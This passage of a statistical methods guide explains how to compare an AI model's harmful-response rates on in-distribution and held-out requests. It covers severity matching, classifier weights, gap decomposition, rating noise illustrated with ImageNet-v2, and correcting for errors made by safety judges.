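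Even ±2.6 slightly understates the uncertainty, because the high-severity rate rests on three harmful answers. One more would raise the standardized held-out rate by half a point. With 3 harmful answers out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0% to 8.5%, and a rate of 8.5% would by itself raise the matched gap to about 4.7 points. Any additional held-out requests the budget allows should be high-severity.

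### Weights from a classifier

Stratification stops working when many properties have to match. Three levels of severity, two intent classes, two levels of ambiguity and three levels of difficulty make 36 combinations. A set of 1,000 requests would average about 28 requests per combination, and some combinations would be empty.

Instead, the researcher can train a classifier to predict from these properties which set a request came from. If $\pi$ is the predicted probability that a request came from the held-out set, a held-out request gets the weight

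$$w = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Requests that look typical of the in-distribution set have a low $\pi$ and get a larger weight. When severity is the only property, the formula gives the same weights as before. Of the 800 low-severity requests in the two invented sets, 600 are in the held-out set, so $\pi$ is 0.75 and the weight is 1/3. For medium severity, $\pi$ is 0.5 and the weight is 1, and for high severity, $\pi$ is 1/6 and the weight is 5. If one set is larger than the other, all the weights change by the same factor, which cancels in the weighted average.

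In practice, the steps are:

1. Give the classifier the rated properties, but not the text. The words "my ex-girlfriend's phone" reveal that a request belongs to the stalking set. A classifier that reads them will be almost certain about every request, and hardly any held-out request will seem comparable to an in-distribution one.
2. Start with a simple classifier such as logistic regression, which gives each property its own effect. It can handle combinations that contain few requests because it borrows information from the others.
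3. Train it on part of the data and predict $\pi$ for the rest, then swap the parts. Otherwise, a flexible classifier can memorize which request came from which set.
4. Compare the weighted mix of the held-out set with the in-distribution mix, property by property. If 50% of the in-distribution requests are highly severe, about 50% of the weighted held-out requests should be too.
5. Calculate the effective sample size, and look at the requests with the largest weights.

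The fourth step matters because a classifier can fail without any obvious sign. If it predicts 0.5 for every request, all the weights are equal and the "matched" gap is just the raw gap. A classifier that treats each property separately can match the overall shares of severe requests and of dual-use requests but miss that the severe ones are mostly dual-use in one set. Adding a term for that combination fixes this. Any errors in the ratings also affect the weights.

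### Splitting the gap into three parts

A matched gap shows how much of the raw gap remains at equal severity, but it gives little information about the part that matching removes. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide the drop in a model's performance into three terms. They developed the method for ordinary prediction models, but it also works for harmful-response rates.

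The method compares the model's performance in two settings only on the kinds of case that both contain. It therefore uses a shared mix, which gives a stratum a large share only if it is common in both sets:

$$m_k \propto \frac{p_k q_k}{p_k + q_k}.$$

For the invented sets, this gives 0.15 for low severity, 0.15 for medium and 0.083 for high. Rescaling these values to add up to 100% gives a shared mix of 39.1% low, 39.1% medium and 21.7% high. With this mix, the model's rate is 11.4% on in-distribution requests and 14.0% on held-out ones. The change from 7.4% to 17.7% then has three steps.

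| Step | What changes | Rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution mix to shared mix | The mix, with in-distribution rates | 7.4% to 11.4% | 4.0 |
| In-distribution to held-out requests | The rates, with the shared mix | 11.4% to 14.0% | 2.6 |
| Shared mix to held-out mix | The mix, with held-out rates | 14.0% to 17.7% | 3.7 |

The three add up to the raw gap of 10.3 points.

The 4.0 points arise because the shared mix contains more of the low-severity requests that the model already answers badly in the in-distribution set. A model whose refusals transferred perfectly would still have this part of the gap. Cai and colleagues suggest giving such cases more weight in training. They trained a model to predict employment from US census data that included too many people aged 25 or under. Reweighting the training data raised the model's accuracy on the general population from 69% to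 80%. A developer could likewise add more low-severity requests to the safety data.

The 2.6 points are the failure to generalize, as far as one can tell from severity alone. The model does worse on held-out requests than on equally severe in-distribution ones. More training on familiar categories may not help much, so the developer probably needs data from the new category.

The 3.7 points come from requests that are more common in the held-out set than in the shared mix. This third term is generally large when the model does badly on cases that its training data rarely or never included. When Cai and colleagues trained their employment model only on people up to 25, this term accounted for most of the drop, and they had to collect data on older people. The in-distribution set comes from the same source as the safety training data, so a stratum that is rare in one is probably rare in the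 other. A large third term could therefore mean that the requests are hard for any model, or that the safety training hardly covered them. A base model's rates on the same requests can help distinguish these explanations.

In the running example, the distinction between the 4.0 and the 3.7 points means little, because both come from the same extra low-severity requests. Cai and colleagues say the division between these two terms can be somewhat arbitrary and suggest treating them as similar in practice. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler split, with only two terms, as standard. This split changes the mix first and the rates second, which gives 7.2 points for the mix and 3.1 for the rates. The 3.1 points are the gap at the held-out mix, so the split works only if the in-distribution set contains every kind of request in the held-out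 set.

The sizes of the terms also depend on the definition of "shared". If each stratum's share is proportional to the smaller of $p_k$ and $q_k$, the split is 3.6, 2.5 and 4.2 points. Cai and colleagues found that such choices rarely changed their conclusions, and here the choice hardly changes the middle term.

The choice of properties matters more, because the middle term contains every difference that the researcher didn't measure. Cai and colleagues show this with an employment model trained in West Virginia that was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, and the method attributed much of the drop to the middle term, as if the same kind of person had different chances of employment in the two states. After they added education and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

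In the invented example, ambiguity plays the role of education. The entire 4-point difference at low severity came from the held-out set's larger share of contested requests. Dividing the low-severity stratum into clear and contested requests changes the three terms to 4.3, 1.0 and 5.0 points. More than half of the apparent failure to generalize came from a difference in ambiguity.

Averages can also hide where a model does worse. Singh and colleagues imagine an algorithm that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The drop could still be large for one group of patients. Their method, SHIFT, tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has an unacceptable drop, and whether it comes from a change in the mix of cases within the subgroup or in their outcomes. The user decides in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth investigating.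 For a safety test, these could be 5% of the requests and 5 points. A matched gap of 1.9 points would be much more worrying if nearly all of it came from requests for working code.

### When the sets don't overlap

All of these methods need overlap, meaning that every stratum in the comparison contains requests from both sets. If a stratum is empty in the held-out set, the weight $p_k/q_k$ is undefined and the model's rate there is unknown. A nearly empty stratum is more dangerous because the formulas still produce an answer, even though the rate for that stratum comes from only a few requests.

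Suppose the invented held-out set had 600 low-severity requests, 395 medium ones and only 5 high ones, with the same rates as before for low and medium severity. Restoring the in-distribution mix would require giving each high-severity request a weight of 100, which would reduce the effective sample size to about 20. If the model answered all five safely, the standardized held-out rate would be 7.8% and the matched gap 0.4 points. If it answered one of them harmfully, the rate would be 17.8% and the gap 10.4 points. Whether the safety training seemed to transfer almost perfectly or hardly at all would depend on a single answer. Even five safe answers would be compatible with a true rate of harmful answers to high-severity requests of up to 45%.

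The best solution is to collect more high-severity requests for the held-out set. If that isn't possible, some researchers cap the weights, for instance at 10. This makes the result more stable, but the held-out mix no longer matches the in-distribution mix, so part of the gap again comes from the difference in severity.

Another option is trimming, which removes the poorly covered stratum from both sets. Without the high-severity requests, the in-distribution mix is 40% low and 60% medium. The rates are then 12.8% and 15.6%, and the gap grows from 1.9 points in the original example to 2.8. The model's answers to the remaining requests haven't changed. The gap grew because trimming removed the stratum with the smallest difference, which made up half of the in-distribution set. The gap now measures only how well refusal of low- and medium-severity requests transfers. The researcher can report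 it as that, but shouldn't use it to support a claim about harmful requests in general, especially when the missing ones are the most dangerous.

The shared mix of Cai and colleagues avoids extreme weights by automatically trimming strata, giving almost no share to any stratum that is nearly absent from one set. In the variant with five severe requests, high severity makes up only 1.5% of the shared mix, although it is half of the in-distribution set. The middle term is then precise enough but gives almost no information about severe requests, even though nobody explicitly decided to leave them out. Anyone who uses this method should publish the shared mix next to the three terms.

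A comparison can still be valid when the two sets overlap in only one stratum. In the variant where all the held-out requests concern chemical weapons, every one is highly severe, as are 500 of the in-distribution requests, so the shared mix is entirely high-severity. The three terms are −5.4, 3.0 and 0 points, which add up to the raw gap of −2.4. The comparison is valid for severe requests but provides no evidence about milder ones.

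A researcher should report that no matched comparison is possible in any of these cases:

- The sets have no stratum in common, for instance because all the familiar requests are mild and all the new ones are severe.
- They have some strata in common, but not the ones that the claim is about.
- The common strata contain so few requests that the interval includes both a negligible gap and an alarming one.

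Merging strata so that both sets have requests in each one can hide a difference in severity without removing it. For example, if "medium" and "high" become one level, but the in-distribution requests in it are mostly high and the held-out ones mostly medium, the table no longer shows that the sets differ. It is better to publish each set's rates by stratum, leave the empty cells empty, and say which requests are needed to fill them.

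## Checking that the match is real

Ratings contain errors, so two sets can have matching ratings for a property and still differ in that property. The best-documented case is in image recognition, where models lost 11.7 points of accuracy on a new set of photographs that researchers had carefully matched to an old one. After other researchers rated the photographs again and corrected for rating errors, only about 3.6 points of that loss remained.

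### ImageNet-v2

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 kinds of object. Its makers searched the web for candidates and asked paid annotators which ones showed the object. By 2019, researchers had been testing models on the same photographs for almost a decade, and the models might have become tuned to them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second test set of 10,000 photographs, now known as ImageNet-v2, to find out whether they had.

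"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" took its new photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, and gave annotators the original instructions. At least ten annotators judged each candidate photograph, and some of the original photographs were mixed in. The share of annotators who agree that a photograph shows the labelled object is its selection frequency, and a low one usually means a confusing photograph or a doubtful label. The new set was then matched to the original on this measure. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish photographs had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, so would four of the ten new ones. The average was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the original, so the new set looked slightly easier, if anything.

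Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, and chance could explain only about one of them. Tuning to the old photographs probably wasn't the cause either, because the models ranked almost the same and the better ones lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder in some way. They also built two easier sets from the same candidates, which showed how strongly accuracy depends on selection frequency.

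| How they chose the new photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued that the sets still differed in selection frequency itself. They explained the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and picks the coins from pile B that match pile A by landing heads every time, which about one fair coin in 1,024 will do. The chosen coins have the same record as those in pile A, but they are still fair, so about half of their next ten flips will be tails. The first ten flips can't show this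 difference because they were used to choose the coins.

A score from ten annotators is partly chance, like the number of heads in ten coin flips. The Flickr candidates included many poor photographs, while ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs. If eight of ten annotators accept a Flickr photograph, it is more likely to be a mediocre one that scored too high by chance than an excellent one that scored too low. For an ImageNet photograph with the same score, the opposite may be true.

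Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators judge each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, so ImageNet-v2, which had appeared to score 2 points higher, scored 4.5 points lower. They then reweighted ImageNet-v2 to match the original set on the new ratings.

| Adjustment | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
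| Reweighting on 5 fresh ratings per photograph | 8.5 points |
| Reweighting on 10 fresh ratings | 7.3 points |
| Reweighting on 40 fresh ratings | 5.7 points |
| 40 fresh ratings, corrected with the jackknife | 4.6 points |
| 40 fresh ratings, corrected with a model of the rating errors | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The new annotators were better paid and had to have a good work record, which may explain why they accepted more photographs from both sets. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also looked for the problem in the original ratings. They repeated the matching with only five of the ten annotators and used the other five as a check. The new set's average selection frequency was 0.71 according to the five annotators used for matching, but 0.69 according to the others. The accuracy drop was also larger with five annotators (14 points) than with ten (12 points), as we would expect if rating errors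 were causing part of it. The original ratings confirm the bias, but there are too few per photograph to show how large the drop would be without it.

The correction may still be incomplete. It doesn't account for some annotators accepting more photographs than others, regardless of content. The original photographs had also passed two rounds of selection several years apart, while the new ones had passed only one.

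Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) propose another cause of the drop in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. A photograph of a desk may also show a lamp, but the usual scoring accepts only one label. By their count, 48% of ImageNet-v2 photographs have several valid labels, compared with 16% of the original ImageNet photographs. Across 315 models, the drop ranged from about 6 to 14 points with the usual scoring, from 0 to 11 when any valid label counted as correct, and from 0 to 6 on a measure of how well a model finds all the valid labels.

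Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the scoring caused most of the drop, but the lists of valid labels for the two sets came from separate annotation projects. In an earlier count of 1,000 photographs from each set, 30.0% of the originals and 34.4% of the new ones had more than one valid label. If those figures are more accurate, multiple labels explain much less of the drop. The effects of multiple labels and selection frequency may also overlap, so we can't add the two reductions together.

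### How much of the difference remains

Engstrom and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. Suppose the true selection frequencies in the unmatched pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The target set follows a slightly higher one, with parameters $\alpha + 1$ and $\beta$. If $n$ annotators judge each photograph, the matched set follows the mixture

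$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{target}} \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{pool}} .$$

The second fraction is the share of the matched set that still looks like the unmatched pool. It shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the true average is 0.50 in the pool and 0.60 in the target.

| Raters | Share that still follows the pool | True average of the matched set |
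|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.57 |
| 40 | 9% | 0.59 |

With three raters, more than half of the original difference survives the matching, although the recorded ratings agree perfectly.

In this simple case, the share of the difference between the sets that remains after matching is one minus the reliability of the averaged ratings. The same formula gives a rough rule for severity scores. If we again treat the agreement among the raters in *DisaBench* as reliability, matching on one person's severity scores would leave 44% to 57% of the difference, and matching on the average of four people's scores would leave 16% to 25%. The relevant reliability is the one within each set, which is lower than the pooled figure when the sets differ a lot, because much of the pooled agreement then comes from telling one set from the other.

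### Noisy severity ratings

Suppose the severity mixes in the running invented example are the true ones and the model generalizes perfectly, so its in-distribution rates at the three severity levels apply to both sets. A single rater labels 80% of requests correctly and the rest one level off, with the errors on medium requests split evenly between low and high.

Of the held-out requests that this rater labels high, 27% are really medium, compared with 7% in the in-distribution set. The rater mistakes medium requests for high ones at the same rate in both sets, but the held-out set contains far more medium requests for every high one, so a larger share of its "high" labels are wrong.

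The raw gap is 7.2 points, all of it due to severity. Standardizing the held-out set to the rated in-distribution mix should therefore bring the gap to zero, but it leaves 2.2 points. That is more than the matched gap of 1.9 points in the running example, so errors of this size alone could produce a gap like that one.

The usual check of the weights wouldn't detect the problem.

| Share of high-severity requests | In-distribution | Held-out, after weighting |
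|---|---|---|
| According to the ratings used for matching | 43% | 43% |
| According to a fresh round of ratings | 43% | 30% |
| In truth | 50% | 33% |

The bias can also go the other way if the held-out pool is more severe than the in-distribution set. The matched requests will then still be too severe, so the model will probably refuse more of them, and the matched gap will be too small.

Difficulty scores from a base model have the same weakness, with samples in place of raters.

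### Remedies

After matching, the researcher should have new people rate both sets and compare the averages. A random sample of a few hundred requests from each set is enough to detect a large mismatch. The new raters must not see the old scores. If the old and new raters share a bias, such as rating blunt requests as more severe, the new ratings will repeat it.

By the formula above, reducing the remaining error to 10% of the original difference between the pool and the target takes 36 raters per request, or 72,000 judgements for 2,000 requests. It is often less work to start with a pool that resembles the target, because the remaining error is proportional to the original difference. Asking writers for requests of a given severity helps for this reason.

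The jackknife is a statistical correction that estimates how the result would change with unlimited raters by checking how it changes with one fewer. Suppose the matched gap is 2.6 points with five raters. The researcher repeats the matching five times, leaving out a different rater each time, and the gap averages 2.8 points. The estimated bias is 4 × (2.8 − 2.6) = 0.8 points, so the corrected gap is 1.8 points. Engstrom and colleagues found that the jackknife probably corrected too little on ImageNet-v2.

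Their other method assumes a shape for the distribution of true selection frequencies and treats each annotator's vote as a coin flip weighted by the true frequency. It then fits the distribution to the recorded votes and estimates how accuracy depends on the true frequency. This method corrects more of the bias if its assumptions are right. In a safety test with few raters, the researcher should report the matched gap with and without the correction. If the two gaps differ a lot, the ratings are too noisy for the matching to be reliable.

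### Judge error

Even perfectly matched requests can produce a false gap if the judge makes different errors on the two sets. Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. Then

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR} \times \text{true rate} + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \text{true rate}).$$

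The first term counts the harmful answers that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. In another invented case, the true rate is 10% and the TPR is 0.9 in both sets, but the FPR is 0.02 on the in-distribution set and 0.08 on the held-out set:

- In-distribution: 0.9 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8%
- Held-out: 0.9 × 10% + 0.08 × 90% = 16.2%

The model behaves equally well on both sets, yet the results differ by 5.4 points. The gap comes from a 6-point difference in the false positive rate, which has a large effect because 90% of the answers are harmless. The same difference in the true positive rate would have created a gap of only 0.6 points.

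*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, found that their accuracy depended on the type of attack, the model under test and the category of harm. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process audio, describes a type of false alarm that could easily be more common in one set than in the other. People who couldn't see the judge's labels checked 500 responses and found 43 false alarms but only 3 missed harmful answers. In all 43, the model had refused and then added something related but harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. If a model refuses familiar requests in one sentence and unfamiliar ones with a paragraph of advice, these false alarms will make it look less safe on the unfamiliar ones.

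*SARSteer* infers that the true rates of successful attacks are lower than the reported ones. That is reasonable for each rate, but the gap between two overestimated rates can be larger or smaller than the true gap.

A single accuracy figure can't rule this out. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes two systems that each have a true rate of 50%. The judge labels 80% of answers correctly for both, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

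### Correcting the rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating the judge's error rates from answers that people have labelled, then solving the formula for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} .$$

In the example, this gives (10.8% − 2%)/0.88 = 10% and (16.2% − 8%)/0.82 = 10%, and the false gap disappears.

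The correction works only if the researcher estimates error rates separately for each set. If the researcher pools the labelled answers and uses an FPR of 0.05 for both sets, the corrected rates are 6.8% and 13.2%. The false gap grows from 5.4 to 6.4 points, because dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any difference the correction fails to remove.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this mistake in comparisons between models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was better. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, separately for each model. For one of the two judges in the biology test, J was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. The same algebra applies when comparing two sets of requests instead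 of two models.

Sets with different values of J need separate corrections, but sets with equal values may need them too, as Fiedler warns. In the example with observed rates of 46% and 60%, J is 0.60 for both systems. The researcher should therefore publish the TPR and FPR for each set, not just J.

The correction also makes the result less precise. If each set in the example has 1,000 answers, the uncorrected gap is 5.4 ± 3.0 points, which looks like a real difference. Suppose people label 200 harmless and 50 harmful answers from each set to estimate the error rates. The corrected gap is zero, but its 95% interval is about ±6 points because the estimated error rates add uncertainty.

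### Auditing the judge

When harmful answers are rare, people can check every answer that the judge flagged. In the example, the judge flagged 108 answers in one set and 162 in the other, and people would confirm 90 in each. They also need to check some unflagged answers, because the judge may have missed harmful ones. Checking 200 unflagged answers from each set brings the total to 670 labels instead of 500, but the interval for the corrected gap shrinks to about ±3 points.

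The audit has five steps:

1. Combine the flagged answers from both sets with a random sample of unflagged ones, making sure that every stratum is represented.
2. Shuffle them, and hide the set, the model and the judge's label.
3. Have at least two people label each answer, using the judge's definition of harm.
4. Weight the unflagged answers to make up for the sampling. If people checked 200 of 892, each one counts as about 4.5 answers. Without these weights, the judge would seem to miss far fewer harmful answers than it does.
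5. Calculate the TPR and FPR for each set, and for each stratum with enough answers.

Checking only the flagged answers reveals the judge's false alarms, but not the harmful answers it missed. If the judge misses more of them in one set, for instance because it is less accurate in that set's language, the measured gap between the sets will still be wrong.

Errors in a small stratum matter more if matching gives it a large weight. In the running example, an FPR of 2% on the 100 high-severity held-out requests would produce about two false alarms and add one point to a matched gap of 1.9. A person should read every high-severity answer, which takes little time for 100 requests.

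### Three checks on the result

**A random split should show no gap on average.** The researcher divides the in-distribution set at random, treats one half as the held-out set, and runs the entire procedure on the two halves. With 500 requests in each half and a harmful-response rate of 7.4%, a single split can easily show a gap of 3 points in either direction by chance, so it is best to repeat the split several hundred times. The average gap should be close to zero, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain zero. If they don't, the weights or the intervals are probably wrong.

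A deliberately uneven split can detect bias from noisy ratings. This check can't, because random halves have the same severity on average, so matching has nothing to correct. To make the uneven split, the researcher uses one rater's scores to put more of the mild requests into one half, then matches the halves on the other raters' scores. Any gap that remains on average is an error of the method.

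Engstrom and colleagues ran a similar test on the original ImageNet-v2 ratings. They used spare ratings to remove the harder photographs from the candidate pool, then matched both the full pool and the easier one to ImageNet on five other ratings. The resulting sets had nearly identical average selection frequencies, but models scored about 3 points higher on the set from the easier pool.

**The result should hold under a second rubric.** Severity scores depend on the rubric, so the researcher should have one group of people rate both sets with a second rubric, then recalculate the matched gap. If the gap goes from 1.9 points to 2.3, the choice of rubric hardly matters. If it goes to 6, the claim holds only for one definition of severity, and the researcher should publish both results. The researcher should also vary the definition of a harmful answer, because a judge that counts partial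 help as harmful may find a gap where a judge that counts only full help finds none. On ImageNet-v2, changing what counted as a correct answer removed much of the drop for many models.

**The analyst should state how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the remaining gap.** Suppose some requests have a feature that nobody rated, such as asking for working code. If the feature raises the harmful-response rate by the same amount in both sets, the part of the gap that it explains is

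$$\text{difference in how common the feature is} \times \text{effect of the feature on the rate}.$$

For the matched gap of 1.9 points, the combinations are as follows.

| Effect of the feature on the harmful-response rate | Difference in how common it must be to explain 1.9 points |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 38 points |
| 10 points | 19 points |
| 20 points | 9.5 points |

Readers can judge whether such a difference is plausible by comparing it with a feature the researcher did measure. Among the low-severity requests in the running example, contested requests had a rate 20 points higher than clear ones and were 20 points more common in the held-out set. An unmeasured feature that raised the rate by the same amount, but was only 10 points more common in the held-out set, could explain the entire 1.9-point gap if the same were true at every severity level. The gap is therefore weak evidence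 that refusal fails to transfer.

An unmeasured difference between the sets can also hide a failure. If a developer claims that the true gap is below 5 points, the analyst should ask what could have reduced a 5-point gap to the observed 1.9. A feature that raises the rate by 20 points would account for this reduction if it were 15.5 points more common in the in-distribution set.
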